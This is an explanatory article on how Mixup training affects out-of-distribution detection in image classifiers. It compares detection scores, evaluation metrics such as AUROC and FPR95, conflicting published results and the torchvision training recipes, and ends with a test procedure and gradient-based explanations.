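# Mixup training and out-of-distribution detection

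## Mixup, out-of-distribution detection and the scores involved

Mixup trains neural networks on blends of their training examples. For an image classifier, it replaces each training image with a weighted average of two images and averages their labels with the same weights. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *mixup* to reduce memorisation of the training data and to improve accuracy on new images of the same classes.

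Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a network learned. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of those classes, because its output probabilities always sum to 1 over them. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, give the example of a diagnostic model, trained on existing lung data, that cannot make reliable predictions about a new disease such as COVID-19. A safe system would pass such a case to a doctor.

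A classifier trained with Mixup to improve accuracy may also need to reject unfamiliar inputs. Published findings conflict on whether Mixup helps or harms this out-of-distribution detection, and interpreting them requires checking what each number measures.

### The detection task

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the training classes and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. A blurred photograph of a known class is still ID, although Zhu and colleagues warn that a detector may wrongly reject images whose style differs from the training data. OOD inputs vary in how hard they are to detect. For a dog-breed classifier, a wolf is near-OOD because it closely resembles the training classes, while a page of printed text is far-OOD.

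Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set up the task in the form that most later work follows, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining its name. The detector computes a number S(x) for each input x, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold τ:

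$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } S(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \text{reject } x \text{ if } S(x) < \tau.$$

In what follows, a higher score means a more familiar input. Some papers reverse the sign, which makes no substantive difference. Engineers usually set the threshold τ so that a fixed share of ID inputs, typically 95%, passes. This requires held-out ID images but no OOD images, which is convenient because nobody can collect in advance every kind of input a deployed system might receive.

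### How Mixup builds a training example

Mixup starts from two training images picked at random, x_i and x_j, with labels y_i and y_j. Each label is one-hot: a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The training program draws a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 and forms

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and horse, and mixup combines a cat image with a dog image at λ = 0.7. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image, its brightness in the mixed image is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The mixed image looks like a cat with a faint dog showing through. Its label is 0.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3, 0).

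The network trains on this mixture with the usual cross-entropy loss, here −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(dog). The loss is smallest, at 0.61 using natural logarithms, when the output matches the label of 70% cat and 30% dog. An output of 98% cat, 1% dog and 1% horse would give a very low loss on a clean cat image, but its loss on the mixture is 1.40. In plain training, which uses cross-entropy on unmixed images with one-hot labels, the loss instead keeps falling as the probability of the single correct class rises.

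Plain training minimises the average loss only at the training images. Zhang and colleagues describe mixup as extending the loss to the lines between those images, which encourages outputs that shift linearly from one class to another as one image fades into the next. They argue that this linearity reduces erratic swings in prediction away from the training examples. However, their argument concerns the space between training images, and a photograph of an unknown class need not lie on a line between any two of them. The formula alone does not determine what the network will output for such a photograph.

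How strong the blends are depends on λ, which the program draws from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Its density is proportional to

$$\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}.$$

At α = 1 both exponents vanish and every λ is equally likely. Below 1 the density piles up at 0 and 1, so one image dominates most mixtures. Above 1 it gathers around 0.5. Integrating the density gives the following shares of draws:

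| α | One image has over 90% of the weight | λ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 6% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 63% |

As α approaches 0, Mixup becomes plain training. Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes. For ImageNet-2012, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, they recommend values from 0.1 to 0.4 because a large α left the network underfitted. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out that at the small values common in practice, Mixup mostly shifts one image slightly towards another. Their variant adds clean images to the training and can use much stronger blends. Two papers that report results for "Mixup" may have trained on very different images, so α is the first setting to check when comparing them.

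Xiong, Xu and Yao's *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* weights the second image by λ and the first by 1−λ, the reverse of the usual convention. Since Beta(α, α) is symmetric, this doesn't affect training, but it flips any graph with λ on an axis.

### Scores from the softmax, the logits and the features

A classifier's last steps offer three places to compute a detection score. The next-to-last layer produces a feature vector f(x), often several hundred numbers that summarise the image. The last layer multiplies these by a weight matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per class, the logits z₁, …, z_K. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

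$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax probabilities lose some of the information in an image's features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) note in *ViM* that some directions in feature space have no effect on the logits, so an image can be unusual in a way that doesn't affect them. They add that the softmax discards the norm, or overall size, of the logits. More exactly, it discards any constant added to every logit. Adding 5 to each one leaves the probabilities unchanged, but doubling each one changes them.

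Two common scores use only the softmax. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the confidence in the predicted class,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k,$$

and Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as the baseline for the field. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

The entropy H(x) runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log K, when all K classes share it equally. High entropy suggests an unfamiliar input, so the detection score is −H(x). The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP but entropies of 0.67 and 0.95, because entropy also depends on how the remaining 40% is divided. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that a softmax confidence of 90% "viewed in isolation" can mislead, because the exponential turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. A score can still be useful for detection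 if it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones.

The next two scores skip the softmax and use the logits directly. The maximum logit score (MLS) is the largest logit, and the energy score is a smoothed version of it:

$$S_{\text{MLS}}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The energy score always lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log K. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who proposed it, define "energy" with a minus sign, as in physics, and then use the negative energy for detection; the formula above already has the sign turned. They also allow a temperature that rescales the logits, here fixed at 1. Taking the logarithm of MSP shows how the three scores relate:

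$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MLS}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x).$$

A change that raises MLS and energy by the same amount leaves MSP unchanged. Liu and colleagues regard this as a defect because familiar inputs tend to score higher on both MLS and energy.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed MLS for a different reason. With hundreds of classes, many look alike, and a perfectly familiar image can get a low confidence because two or three similar classes divide the probability among them. Three invented inputs to a three-class network show both effects:

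| Input | Logits | MSP | Entropy | MLS | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar and clear | (6, 2, 1) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 6 | 6.02 |
| B, unfamiliar | (3, −1, −2) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 3 | 3.02 |
| C, familiar, two similar classes | (6, 5.8, 1) | 0.55 | 0.71 | 6 | 6.60 |

B has the same logits as A, each lowered by 3, so MSP and entropy give the two the same scores. Both also rate the familiar image C as the most unusual, while MLS and energy pick out B. These numbers favor the logit scores, and it would be just as easy to invent an OOD input with large logits that MLS and energy would miss.

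Liu and colleagues argue that logit size reflects familiarity because cross-entropy training raises the logit of the correct class on every training image, and this logit dominates the sum inside the energy score. The algebra supports this, at least for a gradient step taken on the logits themselves. Such a step changes the energy score in proportion to p_y − Σp_k², where y is the correct class, and this quantity is never negative once the network ranks the correct class first. However, cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not fix their overall level. Training tends to give familiar images larger logits, but a change in the training recipe can weaken this tendency.

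*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that logits usually have a higher peak for ID inputs and are flatter for OOD inputs, with more weight on the classes the network did not predict. *TriScore* (2026) notes, however, that some classes have systematically larger logits than others whatever the image, so a raw energy score partly depends on which class the network predicted.

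Feature-based scores go back one layer further and compare f(x) with the features of the training images. For the nearest-neighbour score (KNN), Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length 1 and measure the distance from the new input to its k-th nearest training image:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\lVert \bar f(x) - \bar f_{(k)} \rVert_2, \qquad \bar f = f / \lVert f \rVert_2.$$

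Here f̄₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature vector of that k-th neighbour. Sun and colleagues set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. After the scaling, only the direction of a feature vector matters. The method requires no retraining, but it needs the stored features of the training set at test time.

The Mahalanobis distance score (MDS) replaces the individual training images with a summary of each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of every class c and a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, and score an input by its distance to the closest mean:

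$$S_{\text{MDS}}(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The covariance matrix scales distances by how much the training features vary in each direction, so a deviation of a given size counts for less where they vary a lot than where they hardly vary. The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. Sun and colleagues object that real features fail tests of this assumption, and they prefer nearest neighbours because that method doesn't assume a particular distribution.

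ODIN and ViM also appear often in comparisons. ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), divides the logits by a temperature and slightly perturbs the input image to raise its softmax score, then compares the resulting MSP with a threshold. ViM, by Wang and colleagues, measures how far a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features, rescales that amount into the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and uses that class's softmax probability as the OOD score.

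### Measuring separation

To compare detectors, researchers run each one on ID test images and OOD images and measure how well its scores separate the two. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

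FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. It is closer than AUROC to what an operator experiences, because AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, 100 of them OOD, and its FPR95 is 30%. It rejects 70 of the 100 OOD images and 495 of the 9,900 ID images, so most of the images it rejects are ID. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

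Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Wang and colleagues note that applying any strictly increasing function to a score leaves the evaluation unchanged, so MSP and its logarithm are the same detector. Xiong and colleagues similarly note that lowering every logit on every input by the same constant would not affect OOD detection performance.

An invented example shows why this matters for Mixup. Four ID and four OOD images pass through a classifier after plain training and again after Mixup training, with these confidences (MSP):

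| | ID inputs | OOD inputs | Mean OOD confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Mixup | .99, .98, .97, .90 | .95, .80, .70, .60 | .76 | 15/16 |
| After Mixup | .85, .75, .70, .60 | .72, .65, .55, .50 | .61 | 13/16 |

Pairing each of the four ID inputs with each of the four OOD inputs gives 16 pairs. Before Mixup, the ID input has the higher confidence in every pair except one, where its confidence is .90 and the OOD input's is .95. After Mixup, the ID input has the lower confidence in three pairs, because .70 is below .72 and .60 is below both .72 and .65. AUROC drops from about 94% to 81%. Accepting at least 95% of four ID inputs means accepting all four, so the threshold for FPR95 is .90 before Mixup and .60 after it. The number of OOD inputs accepted rises from one of the four to two, which raises FPR95 from 25% to 50%.

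Mean confidence fell from .76 to .61 on OOD inputs, but it fell further on ID inputs, from .96 to .73, so the two groups moved closer together. Someone who looked only at the OOD column would have reached the opposite verdict, because the network seems more cautious there. Lower confidence on OOD inputs doesn't necessarily mean better separation from ID inputs. For example, squaring all eight of the original confidences lowers the OOD mean to .60 but leaves AUROC at 15/16.

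A fixed threshold can mislead in the same way. With a cut-off of .75, the classifier in the example accepts two of the four OOD inputs before Mixup and none afterwards, but it also goes from accepting every ID image to rejecting half of them. Pinto and colleagues make the point in terms of entropy, which is of little use for telling ID and OOD inputs apart if a network gives high entropy to both. Readers therefore need the matching ID scores to judge what a claim that Mixup makes a network "less overconfident" on unknown classes means for detection.

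Detection also differs from calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the ID images it labels with 80% confidence. It may still give unknown objects the same 80% confidence, so good calibration on familiar classes does not guarantee that a confidence threshold will reject unfamiliar ones.

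## Testing whether Mixup improved detection or worsened it

Published comparisons of plain training and Mixup have produced conflicting results on whether Mixup helps OOD detection. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which OOD images researchers used, which score they computed, and what else they changed in training along with Mixup.

### An early report of better detection

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, mainly studied calibration. They found that Mixup improved it, then measured confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The two OOD sets were photographs from ImageNet classes absent from the training data, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training images.

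The experiment compared a Mixup network (α = 0.4) with one trained without Mixup, and with two methods that adjust predictions without changing the labels. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, chosen after training so that confidence matches accuracy on in-distribution images. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random units switched off and averages the predictions.

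Their plots of the top softmax score show the Mixup network as much less confident than the plain one on both OOD sets. A plot of OOD confidence can't settle the matter alone, for the reason given in the previous section, but they also reported AUROC:

| Method | Unseen ImageNet classes | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
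| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.93 | 70.57 |

Mixup gained 2.7 points on unseen classes and 22.7 on noise. The temperature scaling row is a useful warning. On the unseen classes this method gave even lower confidence than Mixup, so anyone choosing by the OOD plot would have picked it, and it has the worst AUROC in the table. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain that it lowered confidence on ID images as well. (This isn't a general property of temperatures. ODIN uses one to improve detection.)

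The large gain on noise is weak evidence about how well Mixup detects unknown classes. The same researchers also added increasing random distortion to STL-10 images. The plain network lost confidence at first and then regained it as the images moved far from the training data, while the Mixup network's confidence declined gradually. Mixup seems to have corrected a specific fault in how the plain network handled meaningless inputs. That could matter for a camera with a failing sensor, but the 2.7-point difference is more relevant to a system that meets new kinds of object. That figure comes from one architecture and one training set, a limit the researchers acknowledge, and the table does not include the spread over repeated training runs.

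### A larger comparison with the opposite result

Pinto and colleagues ran a broader test and explicitly disagreed. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and averaged their results over five random seeds. The OOD images for the CIFAR networks came from the other CIFAR collection, from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of object). For ImageNet they used ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set. The AUROC figures for plain training and Mixup are:

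| Network and training set | OOD set | Plain | Mixup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | −5.44 |
| | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | −8.47 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | −2.42 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | −2.69 |
| | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | −1.00 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | −0.38 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 84.24 | −4.37 |
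| | SVHN | 93.20 | 89.40 | −3.80 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 87.82 | 84.89 | −2.93 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.33 | 77.02 | −2.31 |
| | SVHN | 82.45 | 76.86 | −5.59 |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 79.89 | 80.14 | +0.25 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 55.97 | 55.54 | −0.43 |

Mixup lowered AUROC in twelve of the thirteen comparisons. The researchers give no error bars, so the three changes smaller than half a point are best read as no measurable difference. These include the single gain and the drop on ImageNet-O, where the plain network's AUROC was already close to chance and had little room to fall.

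Mixup raised accuracy in all five cases. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 96.14% to 97.01%, which cut classification errors by over a fifth. But the model became worse at detecting SVHN inputs, which accuracy alone would not have shown. The share of ID–OOD pairs in the wrong order (roughly 100 minus AUROC) tripled, from 4.0% to 12.5%.

Accuracy on corrupted images would also have been falsely reassuring. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies blur, noise and other corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, Mixup raised the WideResNet's accuracy from 76.60% to 81.68%. Papers often use "out-of-distribution robustness" for both accuracy on corrupted images and detection of OOD inputs, but corrupted images of known classes are still ID. Xiong and colleagues make a similar distinction for failure detection, the task of spotting ID images that the classifier gets wrong. They point out that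 earlier studies found Mixup harms failure detection, but that this doesn't imply it separates ID from OOD inputs less well.

For most methods, Pinto and colleagues used a detection score that ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. It gave poor results for Mixup, so they used entropy for Mixup instead, to make every baseline as strong as possible. Mixup's figures would have been lower still with the energy-like score, so the drops in their table are not the result of an unfairly chosen score. But the table compares two systems, each with a score that suits it, and doesn't measure how Mixup affects any one score.

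Mixing strength doesn't explain why the two groups disagree. Thulasidasan and colleagues used α = 0.4. Pinto and colleagues chose α by validation accuracy, which gave 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on ImageNet. At all of these values, one source image dominates most of the mixed images. The groups also used different architectures, training images and OOD sets, and neither study shows which of these differences reverses the result. For softmax and logit scores, Pinto and colleagues' larger study deserves more weight because it found harm across two architectures and several OOD sets.

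### The torchvision recipes

More evidence comes from torchvision, a widely used library of ready-made image models. It offers two generations of weights for many architectures. The newer ones, called v2, classify more accurately, yet Xiong and colleagues noticed that the best published OOD results nearly all relied on v1. They tested both generations on ImageNet with OpenOOD, a public benchmark that provides separate near-OOD and far-OOD sets. These are the results with the maximum logit score, v1 first:

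| Network | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.18 → 80.92 | 76.46 → 69.20 | 89.58 → 76.47 |
| ResNeXt50 | 77.64 → 81.22 | 78.49 → 72.06 | 89.37 → 79.28 |
| WideResNet50 | 78.50 → 81.64 | 78.69 → 66.56 | 89.02 → 68.32 |
| RegNet | 80.44 → 82.96 | 78.58 → 72.13 | 88.13 → 78.41 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.91 → 72.22 | 72.01 → 73.89 | 88.68 → 80.74 |

For ResNet50, accuracy rose by 4.7 points while the average of near and far AUROC fell from 83.02 to 72.84. The 12% decrease given in the paper's text matches the relative change; the absolute drop is 10.2 points. Average FPR95 rose from 53% to 85%, so at the usual threshold the newer network accepts most OOD images.

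We can't attribute all of this to Mixup, because the v2 recipe makes several other changes. It adds label smoothing, which moves a small part of each label from the correct class to all the others. It also erases random patches of the training images and applies random colour and geometric changes. It changes the weight decay, averages the weights during training, and trains for much longer (600 passes through the data for ResNet50, instead of 100). It also includes CutMix, a related method that pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between their classes in proportion to area.

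To separate these, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on ImageNet200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and added one ingredient at a time to the v1 recipe. They averaged three seeds and again used the maximum logit score. Their supplementary results report Mixup and CutMix separately:

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC near / far | FPR95 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (plain training) | 86.37 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 59.76 / 34.03 |
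| + Mixup, α = 0.2 | 87.11 | 82.47 / 90.49 | 62.21 / 35.81 |
| + CutMix, α = 1 | 86.30 | 78.65 / 86.25 | 73.57 / 54.45 |
| + Mixup and CutMix | 86.86 | 81.48 / 88.70 | 65.49 / 43.87 |
| + label smoothing | 86.87 | 80.74 / 87.25 | 67.81 / 47.82 |
| Full v2 recipe | 88.08 | 78.11 / 85.80 | 77.39 / 61.35 |

Mixup alone worsened detection only slightly in these experiments. Average AUROC across near and far OOD data fell from 87.00 to 86.48, and average FPR95 rose from 46.90 to 49.01. CutMix and label smoothing each worsened detection much more. The paper's main conclusion is that label smoothing and "mixup" harm detection, but its main text uses "mixup" to mean Mixup and CutMix together.

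The "v1+mixup" row of a summary table in the paper's main text is probably mislabelled. It gives an average AUROC of 84.00 and an FPR95 of 57.81, which would make Mixup look several times more harmful than the detailed results do. But those two figures, and the accuracy beside them, match the label-smoothing row of the detailed results, where Mixup has an AUROC of 86.48 when used alone and 85.09 when combined with CutMix.

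Even the half-point loss is uncertain, because two attempts at the same plain recipe differed by nearly as much. The plain-training figures in the comparison are identical to those Xiong and colleagues list for the networks that OpenOOD released. When they trained the v1 recipe themselves, they got an AUROC of 82.43 on near-OOD and 90.84 on far-OOD, an average of 86.64. Compared with that baseline, Mixup lowers AUROC by less than 0.2 points, though FPR95 is still 1.7 points worse.

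On ImageNet200, Mixup worsened detection more clearly as the mixing got stronger, though a mild setting can look harmless. Average AUROC fell from 86.48 at α = 0.2 to 84.70 at α = 1 and 81.82 at α = 10, while accuracy fell from 87.11% to 86.27% and 82.04%. The classifier was worse overall at α = 10, which may account for part of its poor detection. At α = 1, a common setting, accuracy was within 0.1 points of plain training but AUROC was 2.3 points lower, so a weaker classifier explains little of that loss.

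The same researchers found larger losses in detection performance on the CIFAR datasets with a recipe that combines Mixup and CutMix. With training on CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC fell from 81.05 to 77.57 and far-OOD AUROC from 79.67 to 72.68, while accuracy rose from 77.25% to 79.69%. FPR95 on the far-OOD sets rose from 57% to 79%.

### Partial and favourable results

CutMix sometimes improves detection and sometimes worsens it. Pinto and colleagues report results for training with CutMix alone in an appendix, and compared with their plain-training results, there are six gains and six losses across the CIFAR experiments. For the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 86.44 to 91.70 against Tiny ImageNet but fell from 96.00 to 92.25 against SVHN, so whether CutMix appears to help this model depends on which of the two datasets is used for testing.

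They also tried a schedule, borrowed from the training of vision transformers, that picks Mixup or CutMix at random at each step. It beat plain training in nine of the twelve CIFAR comparisons, often narrowly. The worst exception was the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where AUROC against SVHN dropped from 96.00 to 83.46. The ResNet-50 trained on the same images gained slightly on SVHN, from 93.20 to 93.39. In contrast to the mostly positive results here, Xiong and colleagues found that the same pair of methods worsened detection on CIFAR. The two studies used different training settings and networks, and possibly different detection scores, so their results don't show which factor matters.

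The choice of score can change the verdict on a single network. On CIFAR-10, Xiong and colleagues found that mixing lowered far-OOD AUROC from 91.10 to 88.89 with the maximum logit score, but raised it from 92.96 to 94.33 with the nearest-neighbour score. (One of their tables swaps the mixup and label-smoothing rows for CIFAR-10, but the direction of both changes is the same under either labelling.)

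Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, tested detection on classes that look very much alike. They used four collections of photographs, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, and kept some classes of each out of training. For the bird classifier, held-out bird species were near-OOD and photographs from the other three collections were far-OOD. Their own method mixes ID images with collected outliers, but as a check they also ran a version that mixes only ID images. This version improved detection of the held-out classes but rarely helped with the far-OOD images, as measured by the share of OOD inputs rejected at the 95% threshold (100 minus FPR95).

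That pattern is encouraging for near-OOD detection, with some reservations. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a plainly trained network for ten more epochs, using a loss on clean images as well as the loss on mixtures. The baseline had no such extra training. They also tuned the mixing settings for OOD detection on a validation set of outliers, whereas most users of Mixup tune for accuracy. The experiment shows that mixing ID images can help when the network also trains on clean images, but it doesn't test Mixup as the only loss.

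All these detection results concern photographs. Thulasidasan and colleagues also trained text classifiers with Mixup, by averaging the numerical representations of words, but measured only their accuracy and calibration. Mixup might have the opposite effect on detection with X-rays, sound or text.

### A test procedure

The evidence is mixed, so the practical course is to measure how Mixup affects detection for the classifier in question. Most of the steps below guard against a problem in one of the studies above.

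1. Train the network with and without Mixup, and keep everything else the same: architecture, number of epochs, learning rate, weight decay, label smoothing and other augmentations. Train the baseline yourself, since a downloaded one may differ for reasons unrelated to Mixup. If the recipe also uses CutMix, run each of the two alone as well as both together. Record α, and if more than one value is a candidate, test each.

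2. Repeat both recipes with several random seeds. Suppose AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three seeds per recipe, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.5 × √(2/3) = 0.41, so a half-point loss could easily be chance. Bringing the standard error down to 0.25 takes eight seeds. Three are enough to detect losses of the size seen on CIFAR.

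3. Use both near-OOD and far-OOD images. If no natural near-OOD set exists, remove some classes from the training data and test on those. Repeat this with different classes removed, because the choice matters a great deal. In the aircraft collection, Zhang and colleagues' plain network rejected 29.9% of the held-out images in one random split and 15.9% in another. Noise images can supplement these sets but can't replace them.

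4. Compute at least one score from the logits, such as MLS or energy, and one from the features, such as KNN. Then make two comparisons. Using the same score on both networks shows what Mixup did to that score. Pairing each network with its best score shows which complete system to deploy. Choose the best score on one group of OOD images and report the result on another, since picking the winner on the test images flatters both systems. The same rule applies if OOD results influence the choice of α.

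5. Report AUROC and FPR95 for every OOD set, along with ID accuracy, and recompute the 95% threshold for each network. The two measures can disagree: in the torchvision comparison, MobileNetV2's near-OOD AUROC improved from 72.01 to 73.89 while its FPR95 worsened from 73.01% to 74.33%. Small OOD sets make FPR95 noisy. With 1,000 OOD images and an FPR95 near 50%, the choice of images alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points.

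6. Convert the results into numbers of images before deciding. On ImageNet200, with the maximum logit score, adding Mixup and CutMix together to plain training would mean about 5 more correct classifications per 1,000 ID images. It would also mean accepting about 98 more of every 1,000 far-OOD images and 57 more of every 1,000 near-OOD ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often OOD inputs arrive and what it costs to accept one. If they make up 1% of the traffic, 100,000 inputs would bring roughly 485 extra correct classifications and between 57 and 98 extra false acceptances, so the recipe is worth using only if a false acceptance costs less than about five to nine ordinary classification errors.

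## Why Mixup can narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have offered two explanations for why Mixup can worsen OOD detection. Pinto and colleagues look at the entropy of the softmax output, while Xiong and colleagues look at the size of the largest logit. Both explanations start from Mixup's soft labels, and both are incomplete.

### Soft predictions on every input

Pinto and colleagues note that Mixup training rarely uses an unmixed image, because λ is practically never exactly 0 or 1. The network therefore trains on softened labels nearly all the time and, they argue, learns to give soft predictions for every input. Its predictions then have high entropy on both ID and OOD inputs, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

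Mixup still trains the network on many nearly clean images with nearly one-hot labels, so the network could in principle learn to be confident whenever an image looks clean. At α = 0.3, their setting for CIFAR, integrating the Beta density shows that one image has over 99% of the weight in about 28% of mixtures. In CIFAR-10, about one random pair in ten also joins two images of the same class, so its label stays one-hot.

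To see what a network learns, Pinto and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and drew 1,000 random pairs of images from different classes. They blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced values of λ between 0 and 1 and plotted a heat map of how often each level of entropy occurred at each λ. Entropy stayed low at every λ with plain training, even for half-and-half blends, but was higher at almost every λ with Mixup.

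The Mixup loss rewards high entropy in the middle of the map. A network that reproduced the labels exactly would have an entropy of 0.69 at λ = 0.5, 0.33 at λ = 0.9 and 0 at λ = 1. High entropy is more worrying near the edges, where the images are almost clean and the network should be confident.

However, the heat map contains no OOD images, so it can't show that ID and OOD entropies moved closer together. The explanation requires Mixup to raise entropy on ID inputs enough to change their ranking relative to OOD inputs. The evidence for that comes from the separate AUROC results.

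The same paper reports fitted temperatures, which give a further check. Pinto and colleagues chose each temperature T on validation images to minimise the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy. A fitted T above 1 softens the predictions, which means the network was overconfident, and a T below 1 sharpens them, which means it was underconfident.

| Network and training set | Best T, plain training | Best T, Mixup |
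|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.32 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 1.51 | 0.82 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.19 | 1.06 |

On CIFAR-10, Mixup turned overconfident networks into underconfident ones, as the entropy explanation predicts. On CIFAR-100, both Mixup networks were still overconfident, yet their detection also got worse, by an average of 1.4 AUROC points for the WideResNet and 2.6 for the ResNet-50. Underconfidence therefore can't be the whole cause. It may still contribute, since the average drops were larger on CIFAR-10, at 5.4 points for the WideResNet and 3.7 for the ResNet-50.

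A weaker version of the explanation fits all five rows. Mixup lowered the best T in each, so it made predictions softer relative to accuracy, whether or not they ended up too soft. But softer predictions could go with better or worse detection. Thulasidasan and colleagues also credited Mixup's softened labels with lowering confidence away from the training data, and counted this as an advantage. The disagreement is about whether ID or OOD inputs lose more confidence, which a temperature fitted on ID images alone can't show.

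### How soft labels hold back the largest logit

Xiong and colleagues work with the logits directly. Their argument uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which determines how far a training step moves each logit. For logits z and a label t whose entries sum to 1, the loss and its gradient are

$$L = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \sum_{k} t_k z_k, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - t_k.$$

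The gradient is the softmax probability minus the target, p_k − t_k. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a small step directly on the logits changes z_k in proportion to t_k − p_k.

Suppose a network gives the class cat a probability of 0.6. The upward push on the cat logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with a one-hot cat label, but only 0.1 with a label of 70% cat. If the probability is 0.9, the push is still 0.1 upward with the one-hot label, but 0.2 downward with the soft label. Training with one-hot labels therefore keeps raising the correct logit relative to the others, while training with a soft label lowers it once the predicted probability exceeds the label's value.

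Label smoothing gives the cleanest case, because it softens the label and leaves the image alone. With C classes and smoothing strength β, the target for the correct class is 1 − β + β/C. When the top logit belongs to the correct class, its push is smaller than in plain training by exactly

$$\beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right),$$

which is 0.09 for ten classes and the common strength β = 0.1.

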